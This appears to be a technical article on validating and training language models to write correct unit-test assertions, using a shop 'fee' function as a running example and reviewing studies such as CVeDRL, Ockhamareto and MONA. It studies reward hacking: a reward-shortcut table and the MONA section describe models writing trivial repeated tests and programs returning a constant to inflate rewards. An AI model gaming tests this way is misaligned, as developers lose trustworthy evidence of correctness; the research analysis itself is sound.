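Mutation feedback can even introduce a wrong expected value into the tests. When the code contains the faulty condition `total > 100`, the mutant `total >= 100` is the correct program, as shown earlier. A test that passes on the current code can kill this mutant only by asserting that `fee(100, False)` is 5, which is the faulty result. If the mutant survives the existing tests, the tool requests that test and keeps it.

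A person who saw the same mutant could find the fault by asking anyone at the shop whether shipping is free on an order of exactly 100, where `>` and `>=` give different results.

### Review by hand

A reviewer who knows what the program should do can catch both incorrect and weak assertions, even if every model has copied the fault. But the near-chance results in the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues suggest that reading and approving finished assertions is an unreliable way to do so.

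High acceptance rates at companies are consistent with this. Engineers at Meta reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%. According to Foster and colleagues, the engineers tended to accept tests that covered non-trivial code or a tricky special case, and to reject those that covered trivial code or used an outdated style. These reasons concern how useful the tests were. Every test already passed on the existing code, and nobody planted incorrect assertions to see whether the reviewers would notice them.

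Acceptance also varied between teams, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, although the WhatsApp engineers rated the tests at least as relevant to privacy as the Messenger engineers did. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams may have different cultures. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many assertions are correct.

Hiding the expected value until the reviewer has worked out an answer is safer than asking them to approve a test, but it takes longer. It also fails if nobody remembers the rule or the result is too complicated to work out by hand.

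### What to do first on a fixed budget

If the team trusts the code and wants only regression tests, it can run the tests, discard those that fail and use the rest of the budget for mutation feedback. Judges and votes would add little, because the code already supplies the right expected values.

If the code may be faulty, the order below makes better use of the budget. It is based on the resources each check needs and the weaknesses of each, because none of these experiments compared orders.

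1. **Run every test, but don't let a model change the expected values.** Repair compile errors and broken set-up code, and set aside the tests that fail an assertion. This costs almost nothing and preserves any test that reveals a fault.
2. **Ask a model for each expected value without showing it the assertion or the body of the function.** Give it the names, any comments and the code that calls the function. Two or three answers are enough to expose scattered mistakes. This works best for functions with a conventional meaning, such as sorting a list. For `fee`, the model would have to guess the price, and its disagreement would mean little.
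3. **Spend the reviewer's time on the doubtful cases.** Start with failing tests whose expected value the model also predicted, then passing tests on which it disagreed, then values at a boundary, such as an order of exactly 100. An engineer with an hour, at two minutes per question, can settle 30 cases. If there are 200 tests, the first two steps mainly determine which 30 to ask about.
4. **Use mutation feedback last.** By then, the team has corrected the faults it found, so the model is less likely to write stronger tests for the wrong behaviour. If a surviving mutant changes a rule or a boundary, ask the reviewer which version is right before accepting a test that kills it.

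## Training models to write correct assertions

Training can change the tests a model writes, whereas judges, votes and mutation feedback correct them afterwards. A common training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several tests for the same function, a program runs them, and a formula turns each outcome into a number called the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which several of the systems below use, compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make tests with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This method doesn't need people to write example answers, but it can teach the model only what the reward measures.

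Each common reward has a shortcut that would earn a high score without useful tests. Here are examples for the correct version of `fee`:

| What earns the reward | Shortcut | Evidence that models take it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Call `fee(100, True)` and check nothing | Possible, and researchers have warned about it |
| Coverage, if the test passes on a reference implementation | Write few assertions, or weak ones such as `fee(100, True) != 5` | One trained model wrote fewer assertions; weak ones are possible |
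| Coverage that each test adds | Attach a weak assertion to each call that reaches new code | Possible |
| Mutants killed | Assert an absurd value, such as a fee of 9,000, which fails on every mutant | Possible unless the test must also pass on the reference |
| Agreement with a trusted expected output | Choose easy inputs, such as `fee(50, False)` every time | Observed |

### Coverage alone

Suppose GRPO compares four tests of the correct `fee`. One reward is simply statement coverage. The other gives a passing test its coverage and a test with a wrong expected value −1.5. The last two columns show each reward minus the group's average:

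| Test | Correct? | Coverage | Coverage alone | Coverage if the test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(100, True) == 0` | yes | 100% | +0.17 | +1.33 |
| `fee(100, True) == 5` | no | 100% | +0.17 | −1.17 |
| `fee(50, False) == 5` | yes | 67% | −0.17 | +1.00 |
| `fee(50, False) == 0` | no | 67% | −0.17 | −1.17 |

When the reward is coverage alone, the two tests that call `fee(100, True)` earn the same reward, so training does not favour the correct value, 0, over 5. Training even makes the incorrect `fee(100, True) == 5` more likely and the correct `fee(50, False) == 5` less likely, because the incorrect test runs more code.

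A wrong expected value can lower the reward if the failed assertion ends the test early, but a model could avoid this by making every call before the first assertion or by leaving out assertions.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, gave coverage no weight in their reward because rewarding it could teach a model to write assertions that a result "is not None", which run the code without checking what it does. They do not report a model that learned to do this.

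Some rewards depend only on the text of a test. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research, known as RLSQM, that used reinforcement learning to improve static quality measures and reduce undesirable patterns in tests. This can teach a model to write tidier tests, but such measures would score an assertion the same whether it ended in `== 0` or `== 5`. *RM-RF* (2026) describes a model that predicts, without running a test, whether it will compile, raise coverage and kill more mutants. Training on these predictions could teach a model another shortcut, writing tests that the predictor overrates.

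### Coverage for passing tests

CVeDRL combines coverage with a check on the expected values. Shi and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained it on functions whose code they took to be correct. In the basic version, a response in the wrong format earns −1. A response in the right format earns 1, plus one of these amounts:

- −2 if the test crashes.
- −1.5 if it runs but an expected value is wrong.
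- Its coverage, from 0 to 1, if it passes.

This reward does distinguish `fee(100, True) == 0` from `fee(100, True) == 5`. But like a pass filter, it favours the wrong test if the reference is faulty. If the reference used `total > 100`, the incorrect `fee(100, False) == 5` would earn a higher reward than the correct `fee(100, False) == 0`.

The basic version led the model to test ordinary cases and overlook boundary conditions. Shi and colleagues therefore changed the coverage reward to

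$$r = \frac{e^{\alpha \cdot \text{coverage}} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1},$$

which makes the last few branches worth more. If α is 3, for example, 50% coverage earns 0.18 and 90% earns 0.73. They also scored the difficulty of each function from its operators, length and structure. Harder functions earn more for a passing test and a smaller penalty for a wrong value.

| Benchmark | Passing tests before training | Passing tests after training | Passing tests, GPT-4o | Assertions before training | Assertions after training | Assertions, GPT-4o |
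|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 34.5% | 85.9% | 80.8% | 4.38 | 2.41 | 5.35 |
| MBPP+ | 40.3% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 3.48 | 3.13 | 6.12 |
| LeetCode | 20.4% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 3.76 | 2.84 | 5.77 |

Branch coverage also rose on all three benchmarks, to between 92% and 98%. A tiny model can therefore learn to write tests that pass more often than a much larger model's.

The trained model also wrote fewer assertions. Shi and colleagues think it learned to avoid extra ones because each could fail. If a model gets each expected value right 86% of the time, independently, five assertions will all pass 47% of the time and two will both pass 74% of the time. Writing fewer is harmless if the missing assertions were redundant, but the study reports no mutation scores that would show whether they were. The researchers acknowledge that the tests have limited ability to tell correct programs from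 incorrect ones.

Adding the parts of the reward separately shows what each contributed:

| Additions to the reward | Wrong values, MBPP+ | Branch coverage, MBPP+ | Wrong values, HumanEval+ | Branch coverage, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 92.4% |
| Format | 24.4% | 89.8% | 27.5% | 94.8% |
| Format and rare branches | 26.9% | 96.8% | 18.9% | 97.4% |
| Format and difficulty | 15.2% | 92.1% | 13.1% | 94.6% |
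| All three | 15.8% | 97.4% | 12.8% | 97.5% |

The format reward reduced wrong values most, followed by the difficulty adjustment, while the reward for rare branches raised coverage most. Once the difficulty adjustment was in place, adding the branch reward hardly changed the share of wrong values, because a test had to pass before it received any reward for coverage.

### How often an assertion must be right

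Shi and colleagues wanted to use CVeDRL's tests to choose among programs written by another model. They therefore asked when passing a test is evidence that a program is correct. Suppose an assertion is right with probability *p*, and a test reaches the fault in a faulty program with probability *c*. A correct program passes whenever the assertion is right:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) = p.$$

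In their model, a faulty program fails only if the test reaches the fault and the assertion is right:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faulty}) = 1 - pc.$$

By Bayes' theorem, passing raises the probability that a program is correct if correct programs pass more often than faulty ones. That requires

$$p > 1 - pc, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

The example in the last two columns uses assertions that are right 60% of the time and programs that initially have a 50% chance of being correct:

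| *c* | Minimum *p* | Faulty programs that pass if *p* = 60% | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 70% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 46% | 57% |

At the lower coverage, passing the test makes the program slightly less likely to be correct. Higher coverage can therefore compensate for some incorrect assertions, but raising *c* by 40 percentage points lowers the required accuracy by only 14. The gap between the two pass rates is *p*(1 + *c*) − 1, so an extra point of accuracy widens it by 1 + *c* points and an extra point of coverage by only *p*. Even with perfect coverage, more than half of the assertions would have to be right.

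The appendix to CVeDRL derives the same threshold but estimates *c* as average branch coverage. This estimate is optimistic because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault, as `fee(150, False)` does with `total > 100`.

The appendix also assumes that a test with a wrong assertion always passes on a faulty program. In reality, it passes only if the program returns the same wrong value. If that happens with probability *w*, then

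$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faulty}) = p(1-c) + (1-p)w,$$

and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{w}{w+c}.$$

The published threshold, 1/(1 + *c*), is for the worst case, *w* = 1. If *w* is 0.1, the minimum accuracy falls to 17% for *c* = 0.5 and 10% for *c* = 0.9. Accuracy above the published threshold is therefore enough to make passing informative, but not always necessary.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition without assuming how wrong assertions behave. Tests must expose a faulty program more often than they give a wrong expected value. In the same notation, this is *pc* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to the CVeDRL threshold. If the condition holds and the tests are independent, the chance of choosing a faulty program falls exponentially as the number of tests grows.

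CVeDRL's experiments suggest that the threshold can be too strict. CodeRM, a competing test generator, had 97% branch coverage on HumanEval+. The threshold at that coverage is 51% accuracy, but only 33% of CodeRM's tests passed on correct code. Choosing among GPT-4o mini's programs with these tests still raised the share of correct choices from 82.6% to 86.5%. CVeDRL's tests, which passed far more often, raised it to 87.1%.

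A wrong test that every program fails doesn't affect how the programs are ranked, although it would be a nuisance in a developer's test suite. The danger is greater when a model copies expected values from faulty code, because *w* is then close to 1.

Higher accuracy also reduces the number of tests needed. For 100 candidate programs on HumanEval+, Shi and colleagues estimate that raising *p* from 70% to 85% cuts the number of test suites needed per program from 71 to 21.

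### Added coverage, mutants and shorter suites

A model rewarded for total coverage or mutation score may keep adding tests that contribute little. TestDecision therefore rewards each test for the coverage it adds, and MIST-RL rewards each test for the additional mutants it kills.

Rewarding a test for the coverage it adds discourages repetition, but it can also exclude useful tests, as the coverage requirement in a generation loop can. Once other tests have run every branch, a correct test of `fee(50, True)` would earn no reward. Rewarding tests for detecting mutants that other tests miss would give this test credit for detecting a broken membership rule.

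In Ockhamareto, Huang and colleagues trained a model to write a whole suite at once. The basic reward is

$$0.2 \times \text{share of tests that pass on the reference} + 0.8 \times \text{mutation score}.$$

Two additions encourage short suites. The system compares eight suites for each function and gives a suite a bonus only if no other suite has higher quality with no more tests, or fewer tests with no lower quality. It also credits each passing test for the mutants it is the first to kill, and penalises failing tests. In the paper's example, three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Training makes the model more likely to write tests like the first and less likely to write tests like the other two.

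Here are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, counting only the first five tests in each suite:

| Benchmark | Mutation score, MIST-RL | Mutation score, Ockhamareto | Passing tests, MIST-RL | Passing tests, Ockhamareto | Tests, MIST-RL | Tests, Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench | 31.3% | 49.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% | 4.67 | 2.60 |
| HumanEval+ | 74.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 4.94 | 3.10 |
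| MBPP+ | 64.0% | 67.8% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 4.89 | 3.12 |
| CodeContests | 32.4% | 44.6% | 64.1% | 61.5% | 4.90 | 3.04 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 18.4% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 57.6% | 5.00 | 3.33 |

The faults in CodeContests are wrong programs that people submitted, so the gain is not limited to artificial mutants. However, the five-test limit favours Ockhamareto, which wrote about three tests per function on UnLeakedTestBench. The other methods wrote 12 to 16, and their later tests might have killed more mutants.

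No single number of tests suits every function. In a sample of 100 functions, extra tests typically brought little benefit after the third, but that point ranged from the first test to the 14th. Neither the length nor the complexity of the code predicted where it fell.

Higher mutation scores did not always come with more correct tests. Removing the credit for individual tests lowered the mutation score on UnLeakedTestBench from 49.9% to 41.2% but raised the share of passing tests from 68.8% to 77.1%. Larger models trained with the full reward showed a similar pattern:

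| Parameters | Mutation score after training | Passing tests before training | Passing tests after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 49.9% | 27.6% | 68.8% |
| 9 billion | 54.3% | 38.3% | 64.2% |
| 27 billion | 61.0% | 54.6% | 60.1% |

The weights in the reward may explain this. A suite whose tests all pass and kill 40% of the mutants receives a reward of 0.52 before bonuses. A suite that kills 60% of the mutants but has 40% of its tests fail receives 0.60, so training favours the second suite.

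The paper's definition of a suite's mutation score also doesn't explicitly exclude kills by tests that fail on the reference. If those kills count, a test that expects a fee of 9,000 would raise the score to 100%. The penalty for failing tests discourages this shortcut, and the paper doesn't report any model using it.

### Rewarding correct outputs and fault detection together

To catch a fault, a test needs an input that exposes it and the correct expected output. A model can get more assertions right by choosing easier inputs, or it can choose inputs that are more likely to expose faults but fail to work out the correct outputs.

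Liang and colleagues measured this trade-off by training Qwen3.5-9B with different rewards. The model saw only the statement of a programming-contest problem and wrote five inputs with expected outputs. An output was trusted only if at least five accepted programs agreed on it. The researchers trained the model three times with each reward on 506 problems and evaluated it on 142 others.

All the rewards covered format, valid inputs and correct outputs. One also gave credit for the faulty programs that correct tests caught. Another added credit for faulty programs that a test's input would have exposed if the model had paired it with the right output.

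| Reward | Correct tests | Faulty programs the inputs could expose | Faulty programs that correct tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| No reward for faults | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| Reward for faults caught | 45.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% |
| Reward for faults caught and exposed | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| The same, with 50% more training | 42.5% | 25.3% | 14.2% |

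In all three runs without a reward for catching faults, the model wrote the most correct tests but chose less revealing inputs than before training. This is a mild case of the easy-input shortcut, because the tests did not become useless. These models caught slightly more faults than the others, but the differences are too small to rank the rewards, since the three runs with both fault rewards ranged from 11.9% to 14.8% after the same amount of training.

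To test whether fault rewards made models worse at predicting outputs, the researchers gave differently trained models the same inputs. On these inputs, models rewarded for catching faults were 1.2 percentage points more accurate than models with no fault reward. However, the inputs these models chose themselves were harder and lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. Adding the reward for exposed faults reduced accuracy on identical inputs by 0.8 points, so harder inputs do not explain the whole trade-off.

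Models were especially likely to give the wrong output for inputs that could expose more than half of the faulty programs. Models trained with no fault reward gave the right output for 10 of 25 such inputs, and models trained with both fault rewards for only 3 of 27.

Several other systems aim for both goals. UTGen trains a model to find inputs that reveal bugs and predict the correct outputs without access to a correct program, so that the tests can guide automatic debugging. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, which trains two models against each other. One learns to write tests that expose faults in the other's code, and the other learns to write code that passes those tests. Trained with UTRL, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, and the code-writing model did as well as one trained on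 trusted tests.

*CURE* also trains a code writer and a test writer together, without correct programs in the training data. But according to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), CURE still relies on trusted tests to label its generated programs as right or wrong, and UTRL relies on a reference program during training. The review recommends evaluating a finished test writer on new tasks, with independent faults and code from other families of models, since it could have learned only patterns specific to the code writer it was trained with.

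TCS, a system from Xu and colleagues, first rewards a test for matching the reference program's output. Once about 75% of tests do so, it rewards only correct tests that also fail on a particular faulty program. When a small model was trained with the second reward from the start, it received almost no reward for a long time. Training with only the first reward brought modest gains. TCS gives no reward for copying an example from the problem statement. It also has the model write one test at a time, because the researchers expect that rewarding it for the number of correct tests in a group would encourage reward hacking.

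### A model that writes the tests for its own code

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a setting in which a model could make its own work easier. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem. A fixed model then gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was.

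Next, the model being trained wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the tests. Neither reward measured how much of the problem the tests covered.

The researchers repeated the training ten times and judged the programs with separate, trusted tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced high rewards but poor programs. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and the program returned its input. Later in training, the model usually wrote programs that returned a constant.

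This exploit has been observed. The tests in the sorting example all had correct expected values. The equivalent for `fee` would be ten copies of `fee(50, False) == 5` and a program that always returns 5. That program has one statement, so the tests would also reach 100% statement coverage. A developer would need a test of the shop's other rules to see that the program is wrong.

The model learned this strategy because the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests. The researchers' method, MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, so the program's reward no longer reinforces writing easy tests. With exactly the same rewards, the model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests. Its program for the sorting problem sorted the list, and its programs overall did much better on the trusted tests.

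The setting was artificial. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training, and the penalty for long code probably made trivial programs more attractive. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this exploit, but not how often this would happen in practice. MONA also does not prevent exploits within a single step. For example, the model could still write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer.
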